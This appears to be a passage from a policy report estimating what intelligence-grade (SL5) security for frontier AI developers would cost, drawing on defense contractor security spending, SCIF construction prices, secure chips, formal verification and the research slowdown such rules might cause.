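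The Defense Department's notice about continuing the survey, *Proposed Collection; Comment Request* (2020), defines security labor as people whose jobs exist to help carry out the government's rules for protecting classified information, including guards if the rules require them as an additional control. An engineer who loses an hour a day to those rules does not count because the engineer's job exists for another purpose. The survey therefore leaves out the cost of slower research, which may be the largest cost for an AI developer.

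About 70 percent of the facilities gave usable answers, and the department filled in the rest using data from similar facilities. It then removed outliers, averaged the costs in each class of facility, and multiplied each average by the number of facilities in that class. Removing outliers makes the estimate too low if some of them came from facilities with unusually expensive security, although the department planned to check extreme answers with the security officers. ISOO raised the figure by using the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

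The earlier contractor figures are even less reliable. In 2005 the department relied on companies that volunteered. The estimate jumped from $823 million in 2004 to $1.5 billion in 2005, and the department could not explain why, because the survey had no space for comments. A decade earlier the estimate had fallen from $2.9 billion to $693 million within two years. Contractors surely did not cut their security by three-quarters that quickly, so much of the variation probably comes from how the estimates were made.

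### The totals from 2005 to 2017

Government spending on protecting secrets rose steadily after September 11, 2001, as more agencies built secure rooms and emergency operations centers. It reached $7.7 billion in 2005 and $8.81 billion in 2009, according to the National Coalition for History, and passed $10 billion for the first time in 2010, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2011). After another increase in 2011, combined government and industry spending fell by 13 percent in 2012, according to ClearanceJobs' *Cost of classification goes down so does number of documents* (2013). Infosecurity Magazine's *Protecting US secrets costs taxpayers big bucks* includes the contractor figure for 2011, and the Federation of American Scientists (2017) reports the government and contractor figures for 2016.

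| Fiscal year | Government | Contractors | Government dollars per contractor dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $7.7 billion | $1.5 billion | 5.1 |
| 2010 | $10.17 billion | $1.25 billion | 8.1 |
| 2011 | $11.36 billion | $1.26 billion | 9.0 |
| 2012 | $9.77 billion | $1.19 billion | 8.2 |
| 2016 | $16.89 billion | $1.27 billion | 13.3 |
| 2017 | $18.39 billion | $1.49 billion | 12.3 |

The government's security spending grew about 2.4-fold in twelve years, while contractors' spending was the same at the end as at the start. Security management and planning grew fastest, from $1.2 billion to $5.45 billion, while spending on classified computer systems rose from $3.6 billion to $6.59 billion.

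The government's total rose by two-thirds between 2012 and 2015, when it reached $16.17 billion. Some of that rise may reflect changes in what agencies counted rather than new spending, but it is unclear how much, because ISOO could not audit their answers. Extending the trend to 2026 would therefore be risky.

### No official total since fiscal 2017

ISOO stopped the series in September 2018. Its director told agencies that they did not have to submit the cost form for that year and described this as the start of a multiyear reform of data collection (Bradley, *Reporting Waiver Granted for Fiscal Year (FY) 2018 Statistics*, 2018). The next annual report had no cost figures (Unredacted, *ISOO's FY2018 Classification Report to the President*, 2019). ISOO announced in *ISOO Streamlines Data Collection Based on Existing Mandates* that it planned to combine the old forms into one shorter questionnaire,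 but it waived the cost form again in August 2020.

No government-wide total has appeared since. The newest annual report on ISOO's website in July 2026 was the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025), which gives only fragments. The most informative is what agencies reported spending on investigations for security clearances:

- $1.5 billion in fiscal 2021
- $714 million in 2022
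- $300 million in 2023
- $983 million in 2024

The Information Security Oversight Office (2024) thought it more likely that agencies were counting differently each year than that spending had really halved twice. It called the current process "useless".

Spending by the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which runs background investigations and oversees contractors, offers some outside support for this explanation. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), a study by Congress's auditors, reports that DCSA spent about $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion a year on vetting between 2021 and 2025. That vetting covers more than clearance investigations, so the two sets of figures should not match exactly. But a real collapse in investigations would be surprising when DCSA's spending on vetting barely changed.

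The 2017 totals are the latest available, but they are nine years old and ISOO itself distrusted them. Ratios based on them are less outdated than the dollar amounts, because inflation affects both parts of a ratio.

### Three ratios

**Cost per cleared facility.** Dividing the contractors' total by the number of facilities in the survey gives

$1.49 billion ÷ 3,888 ≈ $383,000 a year.

This would pay for perhaps two security officers and their equipment. The facility count may come from a slightly different year, which matters little here. It excludes about 8,000 of the more than 12,500 cleared facilities that DCSA oversees, because the cost survey did not cover them. Those facilities keep no classified material on site, and their staff see it at government offices or at other contractors. Including them would wrongly lower the average to $119,000 per facility.

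**Share of defense contract spending.** The Defense Department's contracts came to roughly $320 billion in fiscal 2017. Contractors' security spending was therefore about

$1.49 billion ÷ $320 billion ≈ 0.47 percent

of that amount. A somewhat different contract total would barely change the result: at $300 billion, the share would be 0.50 percent.

**Government dollars per contractor dollar.** The 2017 totals give

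$18.39 billion ÷ $1.49 billion ≈ 12.3.

Most of the government's money protects its own offices, networks and staff, which it would have to protect even without contractors, so the ratio does not mean that the government spends $12 supporting each dollar of a contractor's security. It does show that only a small part of the system's cost appears in contractors' accounts. The two totals add up to $19.88 billion, or about 6.2 percent of defense contract spending.

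### A first range for an AI developer

The example here is a hypothetical frontier developer with ten protected sites, $50 billion in annual revenue and $100 billion in annual capital spending, mostly on data centers and chips. The round figures make the results easy to scale to a real company.

| Basis | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Average contractor facility | 10 × $383,000 | $3.8 million |
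| Contractors' share, applied to revenue | 0.47% × $50 billion | $235 million |
| Contractors' share, applied to capital spending | 0.47% × $100 billion | $470 million |
| Contractors and government together, applied to revenue | 6.2% × $50 billion | $3.1 billion |
| Contractors and government together, applied to capital spending | 6.2% × $100 billion | $6.2 billion |

The highest figure is more than 1,600 times the lowest. Revenue is the best match for the ratios because the Defense Department's spending on contracts is its contractors' revenue from them. Capital spending is a weaker match, even for a company whose most valuable secrets sit in data centers, because the survey measured yearly costs, mostly wages, and nothing connects those to what contractors invested. The first range is therefore $235 million to $3.1 billion a year. Each additional $10 billion of revenue adds between $47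 million and $620 million.

### Where the averages mislead

The $3.8 million figure is far too low because the average facility is small. Class D makes up 87 percent of the facilities in the survey, and a frontier laboratory would belong with the 21 in class AA. The department does not publish costs by class, but the total sets a limit. Even if the other 3,867 facilities had spent nothing, the AA facilities would have averaged

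$1.49 billion ÷ 21 ≈ $71 million.

The real average must be lower. If each class D facility spent $150,000, for instance, about $980 million would remain for the other 513 facilities, or $1.9 million each. An individual facility could still spend more than $71 million, particularly since the department removed outliers.

Keeping two people in a room around the clock to meet the SL5 Standard's two-person rule takes 17,520 hours of work a year, or about ten full-time employees at 1,800 hours each. If each employee costs $200,000 including overheads, staffing one room costs about $2 million a year, five times the average facility's entire security budget. A developer could reduce this cost by having researchers serve as the second person, but that would take up some of their time.

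The 0.47 percent figure is also too low because it measures security costs against all defense contract spending, including ordinary purchases such as food, fuel and construction. Sensitive work makes up a much larger part of a frontier developer's business than classified work does of defense contracting. The share of contract spending that involves classified work is uncertain. If it were half, a cautious assumption, security would cost 0.9 percent of classified spending, about double the original estimate. If it were a fifth, security would cost 2.3 percent.

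The contractors' figure also reflects a lower standard of protection than SL5. Most decisions to classify information are at the Secret level, not Top Secret, and the government does not check contractors as often as its own rules require. DCSA told the Pentagon in 2023 that it had the resources for only 25 to 30 percent of the required oversight. Its most ambitious proposal would have added 436 people to an industrial security staff of 394. GAO found that the Pentagon had adopted none of DCSA's proposals by September 2025. In fiscal 2025 DCSA recorded 815 security violations at contractors, most of which involved classified information on unclassified systems. A developer that wanted to stop a top-priority state operation would need better protection than this and would presumably have to spend more.

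### How much of the government's share a developer would bear

The government pays for some of the work that protects contractors' secrets. It investigates their staff, inspects their buildings, approves their classified computer systems and warns them about foreign spies. A developer outside the program would have to replace some of this, do without it, or persuade the government to provide it.

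The 6.2 percent figure includes spending on the entire federal system, even the protection of embassies and military headquarters, so it greatly overestimates this support to a developer. DCSA's budget is a better guide. The agency spent $163.2 million on industrial security in fiscal 2025, and it spends $1.2 billion to $1.3 billion a year on vetting. The total is about $1.5 billion at most, or roughly one dollar for every dollar that contractors reported in 2017. This comparison mixes years, and it is too high because much of the vetting is for government employees. But it leaves out other support, most importantly the intelligence agencies' work against foreign spies, whose cost is not public. One dollar of support per contractor dollar seems a more reasonable working figure than twelve.

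ISOO acknowledged in 2005 that even without secrets to protect, agencies would keep paying for many of the same things to meet other security needs. An AI company already has guards, badge readers and a cybersecurity team, so moving to intelligence-grade security would cost it less than the full price of that security. The overlap is mainly in the government's total. The contractor survey counted only labor that exists because of the government's rules, so most of the contractors' $1.49 billion was additional spending.

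These corrections narrow the range from both ends. If half of contract spending involves classified work and the developer replaces none of the government's support, security costs about 0.9 percent of revenue, or nearly $500 million a year for the hypothetical developer. If only a fifth of contract spending is classified and the developer replaces all of that support at the same cost, security costs 4.7 percent of revenue, or about $2.3 billion a year. Both shares of classified work are guesses. The upper half of the range is more plausible because the contractors' figure reflects a standard well below SL5.

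Using a percentage of revenue also underestimates the cost for small companies. By the same calculation, a developer with $2 billion in revenue would spend only $19 million to $93 million a year, but it would face the same attackers and need the same continuously staffed rooms. Ten rooms at $2 million each would cost $20 million before any spending on guards, inspections or secure networks. Intelligence-grade security probably has a large fixed cost, which would take the largest share of revenue at the smallest frontier developers.

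### What contractors do not build

None of these estimates account for the size of a frontier developer's data centers, the main physical difference between it and a defense contractor. DCSA oversees about 5,500 classified computer systems at contractors, fewer than one for every two cleared facilities. Few contractors, if any, have had to protect a data center that holds hundreds of thousands of chips and draws a gigawatt of power, as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. Their spending is therefore almost no guide to the cost of shielding such a building or buying chips with the security features that the SL5 Standard requires.

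The survey would also estimate such costs poorly if contractors had them. It scales up from a year's wages, which suits a facility whose main security expense is its staff, but most of the spending on a shielded data center comes before it opens. If strict security added 5 percent to the price of a $40 billion site, the extra $2 billion would exceed what all cleared contractors reportedly spent on protecting secrets in 2017.

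## What a data center secure against states would cost

Contractors' security budgets contain almost nothing about protecting a large data center, so an estimate has to start from the parts: secure rooms, radio shielding, guards, special chips and well-tested software. Builders and government agencies publish prices for the rooms and some of the shielding. Most of the other prices have to be assumed, so the estimated total is a wide range.

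### The price of an ordinary site

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that a typical AI site costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of that, and land, buildings, labor, power and cooling equipment for the other $14 billion. Per gigawatt of total site power, which includes cooling and other overheads, the cost is closer to $30 billion. The broker Bernstein estimates $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), while Nvidia has said $50 billion to $60 billion, perhaps with future chips in mind.

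Bernstein also estimates the cost of a single rack of 72 Nvidia chips. It comes to $5.9 million, of which $3.4 million pays for computing hardware and $2.5 million for the physical infrastructure around it. A one-gigawatt site therefore holds about

$35 billion ÷ $5.9 million ≈ 5,900 racks.

By Epoch AI's figures, computing hardware makes up about two-thirds of the price of a data center, which limits how much secure construction can add. Doubling the price of everything else would make a site 32 percent more expensive. Security measures that require different chips could add more than that.

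### Secure rooms and radio shielding

The SL5 Standard requires all protected equipment to be in rooms built to the rules for SCIFs. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* puts the cost of a SCIF at $350 to $1,000 per square foot. Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) suggests around $500 per square foot for larger SCIFs and often more than $1,000 for small or complex ones. In December 2025, FEMA (2025) expected to pay $6 million to $8 million for a single SCIF at its Mount Weather site and expected the work to take two years. At $1,000 per square foot, that would buy only 6,000 to 8,000 square feet.

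Small rooms cost more per square foot because some expenses hardly depend on size. The builder Adamo Security explains in *The top factors and applications that increase the price* that every project needs design, oversight, an alarm system, access controls and a soundproof high-security door. A 300-square-foot SCIF therefore costs more than half as much as a 600-square-foot one.

An old budgeting tool shows what the extra money pays for. The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) starts from the price of an ordinary office and multiplies it by factors for size, threat, shielding and location:

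added cost per square foot = office price × sum of the factors.

In its example for a US site, a 7,500-square-foot SCIF without radio shielding adds 0.8 times the price of ordinary office space for construction and 0.9 times for security labor. At an office price of $252 per square foot, that is an extra $202 per square foot for construction and $227 for security labor. The labor covers people who watch the building work so that nobody hides a listening device in a wall.

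Radio shielding raises the construction factor by 0.7 and the labor factor by 0.1, which adds another $202 per square foot. If the building also faces the highest threat category, the factors add up to 2.9, and the total extra cost is $732 per square foot. This guidance expired in 2014. Assuming construction prices have doubled since 2012, the same room would now cost about $1,460 per square foot more than an ordinary office.

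A data hall has less wall to shield per square foot of floor than an office, which makes it cheaper to shield. But it also needs thick power cables and a lot of cooling equipment, which raise the price because every pipe, duct or cable that passes through the shield can let signals out unless the builder treats the opening. These openings probably matter more in a hall full of liquid-cooled racks.

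Prices may also have risen because the rules became stricter. According to Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges*, the US government updated its SCIF standard in March 2025 to require stronger protection against radio and electromagnetic threats. Lawyers at Holland & Knight called the new construction rules the largest change in 15 years. Area Development's range dates from around the time of the update and may be too low for rooms that meet the new rules.

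Restrictions on who can do the work also add to the cost. For SCIFs inside the United States, the Department of Defense's *UFC 4-010-05* (2023) requires construction by American companies using US citizens or other "U.S. persons", and alarm installers must be citizens who have passed a trustworthiness check. A developer that certifies its own buildings, as the SL5 Standard allows, could relax these rules to save money, but this would increase the risk that someone tampers with the building before it opens.

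### Building security in or adding it later

Retrofitting usually costs more than building new. Holland & Knight (2025) warns landlords that upgrading an existing SCIF to the new standard may cost more than a complete rebuild, because the standard requires changes to the walls and internal structure. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on interviews and other input from 21 security experts, reaches a similar conclusion about data centers and adds that some features have to be built in from the start.

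Even a change during construction can be costly. Adamo Security's *Best practices for navigating TEMPEST requirements throughout the project life cycle* describes builders who start work before a government specialist has approved their protection against signal leaks. If the specialist then asks for waveguides (metal tubes that let air through but block radio waves) in the ventilation system, the project may need a complete redesign.

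Planners can easily miss these items because standard prices omit them. The Department of Defense's *DoD Facilities Pricing Guide* (2026) includes the conduits and trays for an alarm system in its standard building costs, but excludes the alarm system itself, its installation, cybersecurity, and stronger protection against terrorism. A developer could likewise keep its options open cheaply by preparing the space and wiring for alarms and installing them later. This does not work for shielding, which has to form a continuous shell.

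Retrofitting an AI site has a further cost because the chips sit idle during construction. A one-gigawatt site holds about $20 billion of computing hardware, according to Bernstein's figures. If the hardware lasts five years, it loses about $4 billion in value each year, so a six-month shutdown would waste about $2 billion on top of construction costs. A developer could reduce this loss by closing one hall at a time, but the halls still awaiting work would stay exposed for longer.

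Combining secure spaces also saves money. The Pentagon's criteria advise planners to merge several SCIFs into one with separate areas inside, which reduces the cost of alarms, accreditation and upkeep. A developer that spreads its protected work over many small offices loses this saving.

### What government cloud regions cost

Cloud companies already run data centers for secret government work, so the security premium could in principle be estimated from their prices. Amazon plans to invest up to $50 billion in nearly 1.3 gigawatts of AI and supercomputing capacity for the US government, or about $38 billion per gigawatt. That is 10 percent above Bernstein's estimate for an ordinary site, 28 percent above Epoch AI's estimate per gigawatt of total power, and 13 percent below Epoch AI's estimate per gigawatt of server power.

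The comparison therefore does not show a clear premium. The plan also covers both Top Secret and Secret regions and GovCloud, Amazon's separate service for sensitive but unclassified government work. If most of the capacity goes to GovCloud, the average is a poor guide to the cost of the secret sites. Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026) repeats the plan's total without breaking it down by type of region.

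According to CloudPrice's *GovCloud (US-West)*, a common set of computers costs 10.0 percent more to rent there than in Amazon's cheapest region. CloudPrice's *GovCloud (US-East)* puts the difference at 17.8 percent for the eastern region. But more than half of Amazon's 36 regions are more expensive than the western one, presumably for reasons such as land and electricity, so the 10 percent may have little to do with security.

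Rental premiums also may not reflect the cost of construction, because a cloud company can recover the expense of a secret region through a large long-term contract and charge ordinary hourly prices. Oracle sells air-gapped regions to the US military and advertises consistent global pricing, but this does not show what the regions cost to build. Government clouds suggest that a provider can sell protected computing at scale without a ruinous markup, but they were not designed to the SL5 Standard, so their prices do not show what it costs to stop a top-priority operation by another state.

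### The published total and the missing specification

The best-known figure for a full-scale site is Nevo's "tens of billions" for government-owned SL5 facilities. Nevo's figure is for the whole construction effort, which would involve several agencies, AI developers, chip manufacturers and cloud providers, and it is not broken down. Because an ordinary one-gigawatt site already costs $30 billion or more, the total probably includes the chips and buildings a developer would buy anyway, and the security premium may be a small part of it.

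If a government built such a site and a developer used it instead of its own, the developer would avoid most of the ordinary cost of a data center as well as the added cost of security. Nevo's total is a reasonable guide to what a public program would have to raise, but it is a poor measure of how much security adds.

Better estimates are lacking partly because builders do not yet have a complete official specification to price. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that the most common security standards were not written with AI training in mind. NIST's July 2026 draft begins to address this by comparing AI data centers with scientific supercomputers, for which the agency already has guidance. The draft covers only the computing environment, meaning how people and programs access, manage, process and store AI data. It leaves fences, buildings,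 the control systems for power and cooling, suppliers and staff to later work, and these include most of what a builder would need to price.

### RAND's site for running trained models

RAND's August 2026 design avoids much of the expense because the site never trains a model. One-way links called data diodes connect the site's partitions.

An ordinary network link carries signals in both directions, because even a computer that only downloads a file must confirm what it has received. A typical data diode has a light transmitter on one side and only a light detector on the other, so the receiving side cannot send anything back, even if an attacker takes over its software. But the sender gets no confirmation that a message arrived, so it has to send extra copies or error-correcting data.

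To answer questions, such a site can receive them through one diode and send answers out through another. The second diode does not stop theft on its own, since a file of weights can travel through it just as an answer can. The site should therefore be partitioned so that the machines holding the weights can reach the exit only through a small, simple component that checks the format and amount of what leaves. An attacker who breaks into the part that receives questions would then still be cut off from the weights.

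The small component has to work perfectly, so RAND relies on formal methods, which prove mathematically that a design follows stated rules. The proofs cover the rules for passing data between partitions, and RAND applies formal methods from the initial concept to the circuits. A proof is feasible only if the design is small, which is one reason RAND leaves out every feature the site does not need.

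*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) reaches similar choices by a different method. Steve Comer, of RAND, and William Young, a security consultant, began with the losses an AI data center must prevent and then removed unnecessary steps and features. Their design has fixed software, no networking, custom equipment, tight limits on physical deliveries and very few people inside. The design allows for delays and downtime. They think adding controls to a general-purpose data center has limited upside, and suggest treating the site more like a factory.

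Each of these limits removes a cost. Engineers only have to check software once if it doesn't change, and a site with few staff needs fewer shielded offices and escorts. If users can tolerate interruptions, the developer can buy less backup equipment. During training, however, researchers change their code daily, new data keeps arriving, and thousands of racks constantly exchange results, so the protected area is larger and the security team has to keep rechecking it.

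The savings require giving up flexibility. A model with no network connection cannot browse the web or work inside a customer's systems, which rules out much of what customers now pay for. The site also cannot undo an earlier theft, such as a spy copying the weights from a poorly guarded training cluster. But the site still makes sabotage harder and protects users' questions and the model's answers, which may be enough for a government that uses the model for military or intelligence work.

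### Hardware that vendors do not yet sell

Unlike RAND's inference site, a full SL5 training site needs products that do not exist yet. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes two that would also make inference safer. One is a tamper-resistant module for storing weights that would erase its secrets if it detected an intrusion. The current US standard for such equipment, FIPS 140-3, does not explicitly cover state attackers. Leading firms estimate that developing protection against them would take 18 months to four years. For network encryptors, the SL5 Standard accepts FIPS 140-3 Level 3 as the minimum, but it also requires two from different suppliers.

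The other product is a chip that can only run trained models. It would accept a short list of instructions, with no general-purpose commands that an attacker could use to copy the weights. These restrictions would help secure the chip but make it useless for research.

Signing each program is not enough on ordinary AI chips. Thiergart and colleagues describe "composition attacks", in which an attacker gets data out by combining permitted operations that are individually harmless. One possible remedy is a research design called Ascend-CC, in which the chip's firmware checks the order of tasks and the design does not rely on a trusted host processor. Another is to merge many small operations into larger programs and verify that no combination of them leaks data. This approach does not need the chip maker's help, but it requires more work from the developer's engineers.

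According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's Rubin generation of hardware extends encryption to the whole rack, which improves on one weakness of earlier designs. That alone would not address the Standard's concern about physical attacks on the chip.

Special chips are expensive mainly because their development cost has to be spread over the number sold. Suppose a secure chip costs a hypothetical $500 million to develop. A developer that needs only 100 racks would pay an extra $5 million per rack, nearly doubling the price of the site. Across 6,000 racks, the same cost would add about $83,000 per rack, or 1.4 percent. A developer can therefore afford a small secure site only if it uses existing chips or shares the development cost with many other buyers.

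Waiting for secure chips could cost even more. A Rubin rack performs 3.6 exaflops when running models, compared with 1.44 for the comparable Blackwell rack, so a developer whose secure chips were one generation behind would need 2.5 times as many racks to do the same work. A lag of this size would matter far more than the price of shielded walls. Older racks would be cheaper, but perhaps not by enough to make up the difference.

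### The cost of software assurance

Shielding is of little use if the software inside has a flaw that lets an attacker take control. Testing finds many flaws, but only proof can rule out a whole class of them. Proof has long been too expensive for all but the smallest programs. The standard example is seL4, an operating system core of roughly 10,000 lines of code that took 20 person-years to verify.

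At an assumed $300,000 per person-year, the seL4 proof would cost $6 million, or $600 per line. Nevo notes that leading AI laboratories can have codebases of up to billions of lines. Proving one billion lines correct at the same rate would cost $600 billion, far more than any data center. A developer could afford to verify only the small parts of the code that guard the weights.

AI models may change this calculation because they can write proofs that a separate program checks step by step, so a developer does not have to trust the model that wrote the proof.

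A developer can also save money by proving less. The seL4 proof covers everything the kernel is meant to do, while a narrower proof might show only that a program never makes a memory error. That would be useful because many attacks exploit memory errors, but it would not show that the program does its job correctly. People still have to judge whether the specification states the right property, because proving the wrong one gives no protection.

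Cheaper proofs would help an inference site first, because its software is small and fixed. They may eventually matter more for training. If a model can update a proof within hours of a code change, researchers could change their software every day and still keep it proven. Nevo wants DARPA to develop verification tools for organizations with no expertise in the field, though AI companies may build them without waiting for DARPA.

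### A worked example

The example compares two new sites. The small one runs trained models on 100 racks and costs $590 million before any extra security. The large one trains models on 6,000 racks, uses about a gigawatt, and costs $35.4 billion. Both prices are based on Bernstein's figure of $5.9 million per rack.

The floor areas, 40,000 square feet of protected space at the small site and 2 million at the large one, are assumptions. Construction costs $500 per square foot in the low case, which is Plante Moran's figure for large SCIFs. The high case uses $1,500, slightly above the Army model's figure after doubling it for inflation. Using the full SCIF price slightly overstates the low case, because that price includes what an ordinary building would have cost anyway.

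The SL5 Standard follows the government rule that someone must respond to an alarm within five minutes if secret material is accessible outside a safe, or within 15 minutes if it is locked away. Running servers cannot go in a safe, so the five-minute rule presumably applies, and guards would have to be on site. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five employees, which costs about $1 million a year at $200,000 each. The example assumes 5 to 15 posts at the small site and 30 to 100 at the large one.

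| Part | Basis for the price | Small inference site | Large training site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure construction and shielding | Published prices of $500 to $1,500 per square foot, the upper one adjusted for assumed inflation | $20–60 million | $1.0–3.0 billion |
| Shielded racks | Assumed: $60,000 to $300,000 each | $6–30 million | $360 million–$1.8 billion |
| Encryptors, one-way links, alarms and fences | Assumed lump sum | $5–20 million | $50–300 million |
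| More secure chips | Assumed: 2 to 10 percent more than Bernstein's hardware price | $7–34 million | $410 million–$2.0 billion |
| Software assurance | Assumed lump sum | $10–60 million | $100–600 million |
| Guards and escorts for five years | Assumed: $1 million per post per year | $25–75 million | $150–500 million |
| **Total** | | **$73–279 million** | **$2.1–8.2 billion** |
| **Share of the site's price** | | **12–47 percent** | **6–23 percent** |

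Only the construction costs rest on published security prices. They make up about half of the large site's low total, a little over a third of its high total, and about a quarter of the small site's. The other cost estimates could easily be off by a factor of two. With every assumed price in the high case doubled, the large site would cost $13.5 billion extra, or 38 percent of its ordinary price.

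Security costs much less in dollars at the small site but makes up a larger share of the site's cost, because guards and software are expensive however few racks there are. Together they account for nearly half of the total there, compared with about an eighth at the large site. A developer could spread the software cost over several identical inference sites but could do little to reduce the cost of guards, since each site needs its own.

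Even the high total for securing the large site, $8.2 billion, is smaller than the difference between estimates of what an ordinary site costs. Adding it to Bernstein's price gives about $44 billion, which is less than the $50 billion to $60 billion that Nvidia quotes for a gigawatt without any of this protection. A developer that can afford the site can probably afford to secure it, provided that suitable chips are available on time.

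The hypothetical developer with $100 billion in annual capital spending would pay $6 billion to $23 billion a year to protect everything it builds. It could instead use a fifth of the new capacity for its most sensitive models and protect only that fifth to this standard, which would cost $1.2 billion to $4.7 billion a year. Most of this would be on top of the $500 million to $2.3 billion a year estimated from contractors' spending, because that estimate left out the shielding and chips.

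## How much strict security slows research

By the estimates above, intelligence-grade protection adds 6 to 23 percent to the price of a large training site. A developer may lose more through slower research, and extra spending cannot easily make up the lost time. Nobody has run a frontier laboratory under SL5 rules, and Thiergart and colleagues give no figure for the slowdown. An estimate therefore has to draw on the steps involved in the work, earlier secret research, and a guess at how much of a developer's work the rules would cover.

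### One experiment in two laboratories

Suppose a researcher finds a newly published set of hard programming problems. She wants to train her company's best model on half of them, test it on the rest, and then study its internal activity to learn why it still fails on some.

In an ordinary laboratory, a researcher downloads the problems for a training run in minutes and writes her code in an interactive session connected to the model. When the code crashes, she changes a line and tries again, perhaps a dozen times in an afternoon. The training run takes two days. She then copies recordings of the model's activity to her own machine, looks for patterns, and consults someone on another team who has seen a similar failure.

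Under SL5, the first delay comes from screening the dataset. The screening rules cover everything a model might take in, including code and configuration files, and call for stricter thresholds on training data. The dataset can't be brought in until software, and sometimes a human reviewer, clears it. Strict thresholds catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms, so the delay depends partly on how many reviewers the developer employs.

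The next delay comes from her code. Nobody may program interactively inside the enclave that holds the weights, so she debugs on a less sensitive model outside it, then submits the program for testing and signing. Some errors will appear only when the program runs on the real weights, and fixing each one requires another submission. She will presumably check her work more carefully when a mistake delays her by half a day instead of a minute, and the extra checking also takes time.

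The training run takes as long as before if the chips are the same. The results are harder to handle, because recordings of a model's internal activity are far larger than its answers. If a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 two-byte numbers per token, one token generates two megabytes. At a cap of 100 kilobytes a second, the recording of a 1,000-token answer would take more than five hours to leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues therefore place the study of internal activity inside the enclave, where researchers can run only signed analysis programs, so a new idea for a chart may need a new program.

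A researcher doing classified work may also have fewer people to ask. In *Security Classification of Information*, a reference work written mainly for officials who classify nuclear research, Quist writes that ideas usually enter a laboratory through a few well-connected colleagues who pass them on in conversation. In classified fields, most information travels in written reports instead. Even two colleagues with the same clearance cannot fully discuss a problem if one of them has no "need to know". Quist adds that errors last longer when few experts can review the work.

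The table gives invented but plausible figures for each stage, in working days. "Own work" is the time the researcher spends on the stage, excluding waiting.

| Stage | Elapsed, ordinary | Elapsed, SL5 | Own work, ordinary | Own work, SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bringing in the dataset | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Writing and debugging code | 1.0 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Training run | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 |
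| Studying the results | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Consulting colleagues | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| **Total** | **4.5** | **8.0** | **2.5** | **3.2** |

She works at 56 percent of her former speed (4.5 ÷ 8.0) if she does one experiment at a time, and at 78 percent (2.5 ÷ 3.2) if she fills every wait with other experiments. Most researchers would fall between these figures, because they can run several projects at once but often need one result before they know what to try next.

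A developer could shorten some of these delays without weakening the protection much. It could keep screened copies of common datasets and software documentation on the SL5 Network, approve standard analysis programs in advance, and staff the signing team well enough to answer within an hour. If each of its three submissions took an hour instead of half a day, the SL5 experiment would take about 6.9 days rather than 8.

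### Training one model at several sites

Training across sites raises a different problem, which more reviewers would not solve. When many chips train one model, each calculates how the weights should change based on its own slice of the data. The chips then combine these changes so they all start the next step with the same weights.

The combined change contains roughly as many numbers as the model. For a two-terabyte model that takes ten seconds per step, two sites would have to exchange about 200 gigabytes a second, two million times the cap of 100 kilobytes a second used in the earlier examples. Even one exchange a day would need about 23 megabytes a second, or 230 times the cap. The developer could raise the cap, but any link fast enough to carry a day's changes could also carry a stolen copy of the weights in a day.

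Encrypted disks avoid the cap, since a courier can carry two terabytes. But each site would train alone for 8,640 steps between deliveries, and the two copies of the model would diverge. Thiergart and colleagues suggest daily deliveries only for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. Much of the computing in reinforcement learning goes into the attempts, which each site can make separately.

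If the workaround fails, a developer with two equal sites can use only one of them for its largest training run, which then takes about twice as long. It could still use the second site's chips for other models or for research. It could also build one larger campus if it decides years ahead and can find enough power in one place. The limit to one site may be the most burdensome restriction in the design for a developer that has already spread its data centers around the country. It could become unnecessary if long-distance encrypted links prove safe enough.

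### The Manhattan Project dispute

The best-known argument about secrecy and speed concerns the American atomic bomb project. Leo Szilard, the physicist who had thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, opposed the army's compartmentalization, which forbade people to discuss anything beyond their own tasks. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, disliked him immediately. According to the Department of Energy's *Leo Szilard*, Groves drafted a letter in October 1942 proposing to intern him for the rest of the war, and kept him under surveillance after an investigation found nothing. Szilard stayed at the project's Chicago laboratory but was not central to its work.

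Strict compartmentalization in the uranium program predated Groves. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* traces it to 1940, two years before the army took over.

Several facts support Szilard. Groves himself told a Senate committee in 1946 that scientists do better work when they know more about their own and related fields, and that secrecy might sometimes keep them from doing their best, though he thought military security mattered more. Quist also cites a 1946 report on wartime science in general, according to which secrecy "merely slowed down our own production". At Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb, the director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted on weekly colloquia because he thought open exchange was essential for solving hard problems. The Nuclear Museum describes this as an exception that applied only to the top scientists and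 only inside the fence.

Groves also has a good case. The Los Alamos scientists designed and built the weapons from scratch in less than three years. Quist points out that the project employed most of the world's leading experts in the field, so information could still flow among the people best able to use it. Groves was also willing to put speed ahead of security. He cleared Oppenheimer in July 1943 because the project needed him, even though an army investigator suspected that Oppenheimer still had ties to the Communist Party. Groves later recalled that "speed of accomplishment was paramount."

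Secrecy also slowed the enemy's research. German physicists mismeasured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and stopped seriously considering it for reactors. American physicists had the correct value and kept it out of the journals. Quist thinks German research would probably have gone much better if they had published it.

Neither side estimates the delay in months, and we can't observe how long the Manhattan Project would have taken without the security rules. Compartmentalization probably slowed some of the scientists, but it is less clear whether it delayed the bomb, because the project also had to build enormous plants to produce uranium and plutonium. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) stresses that Groves saw the scientists' work as one of many critical components. If the plants determined the schedule, slowing some of the physicists would have had little effect on when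 the bomb was finished.

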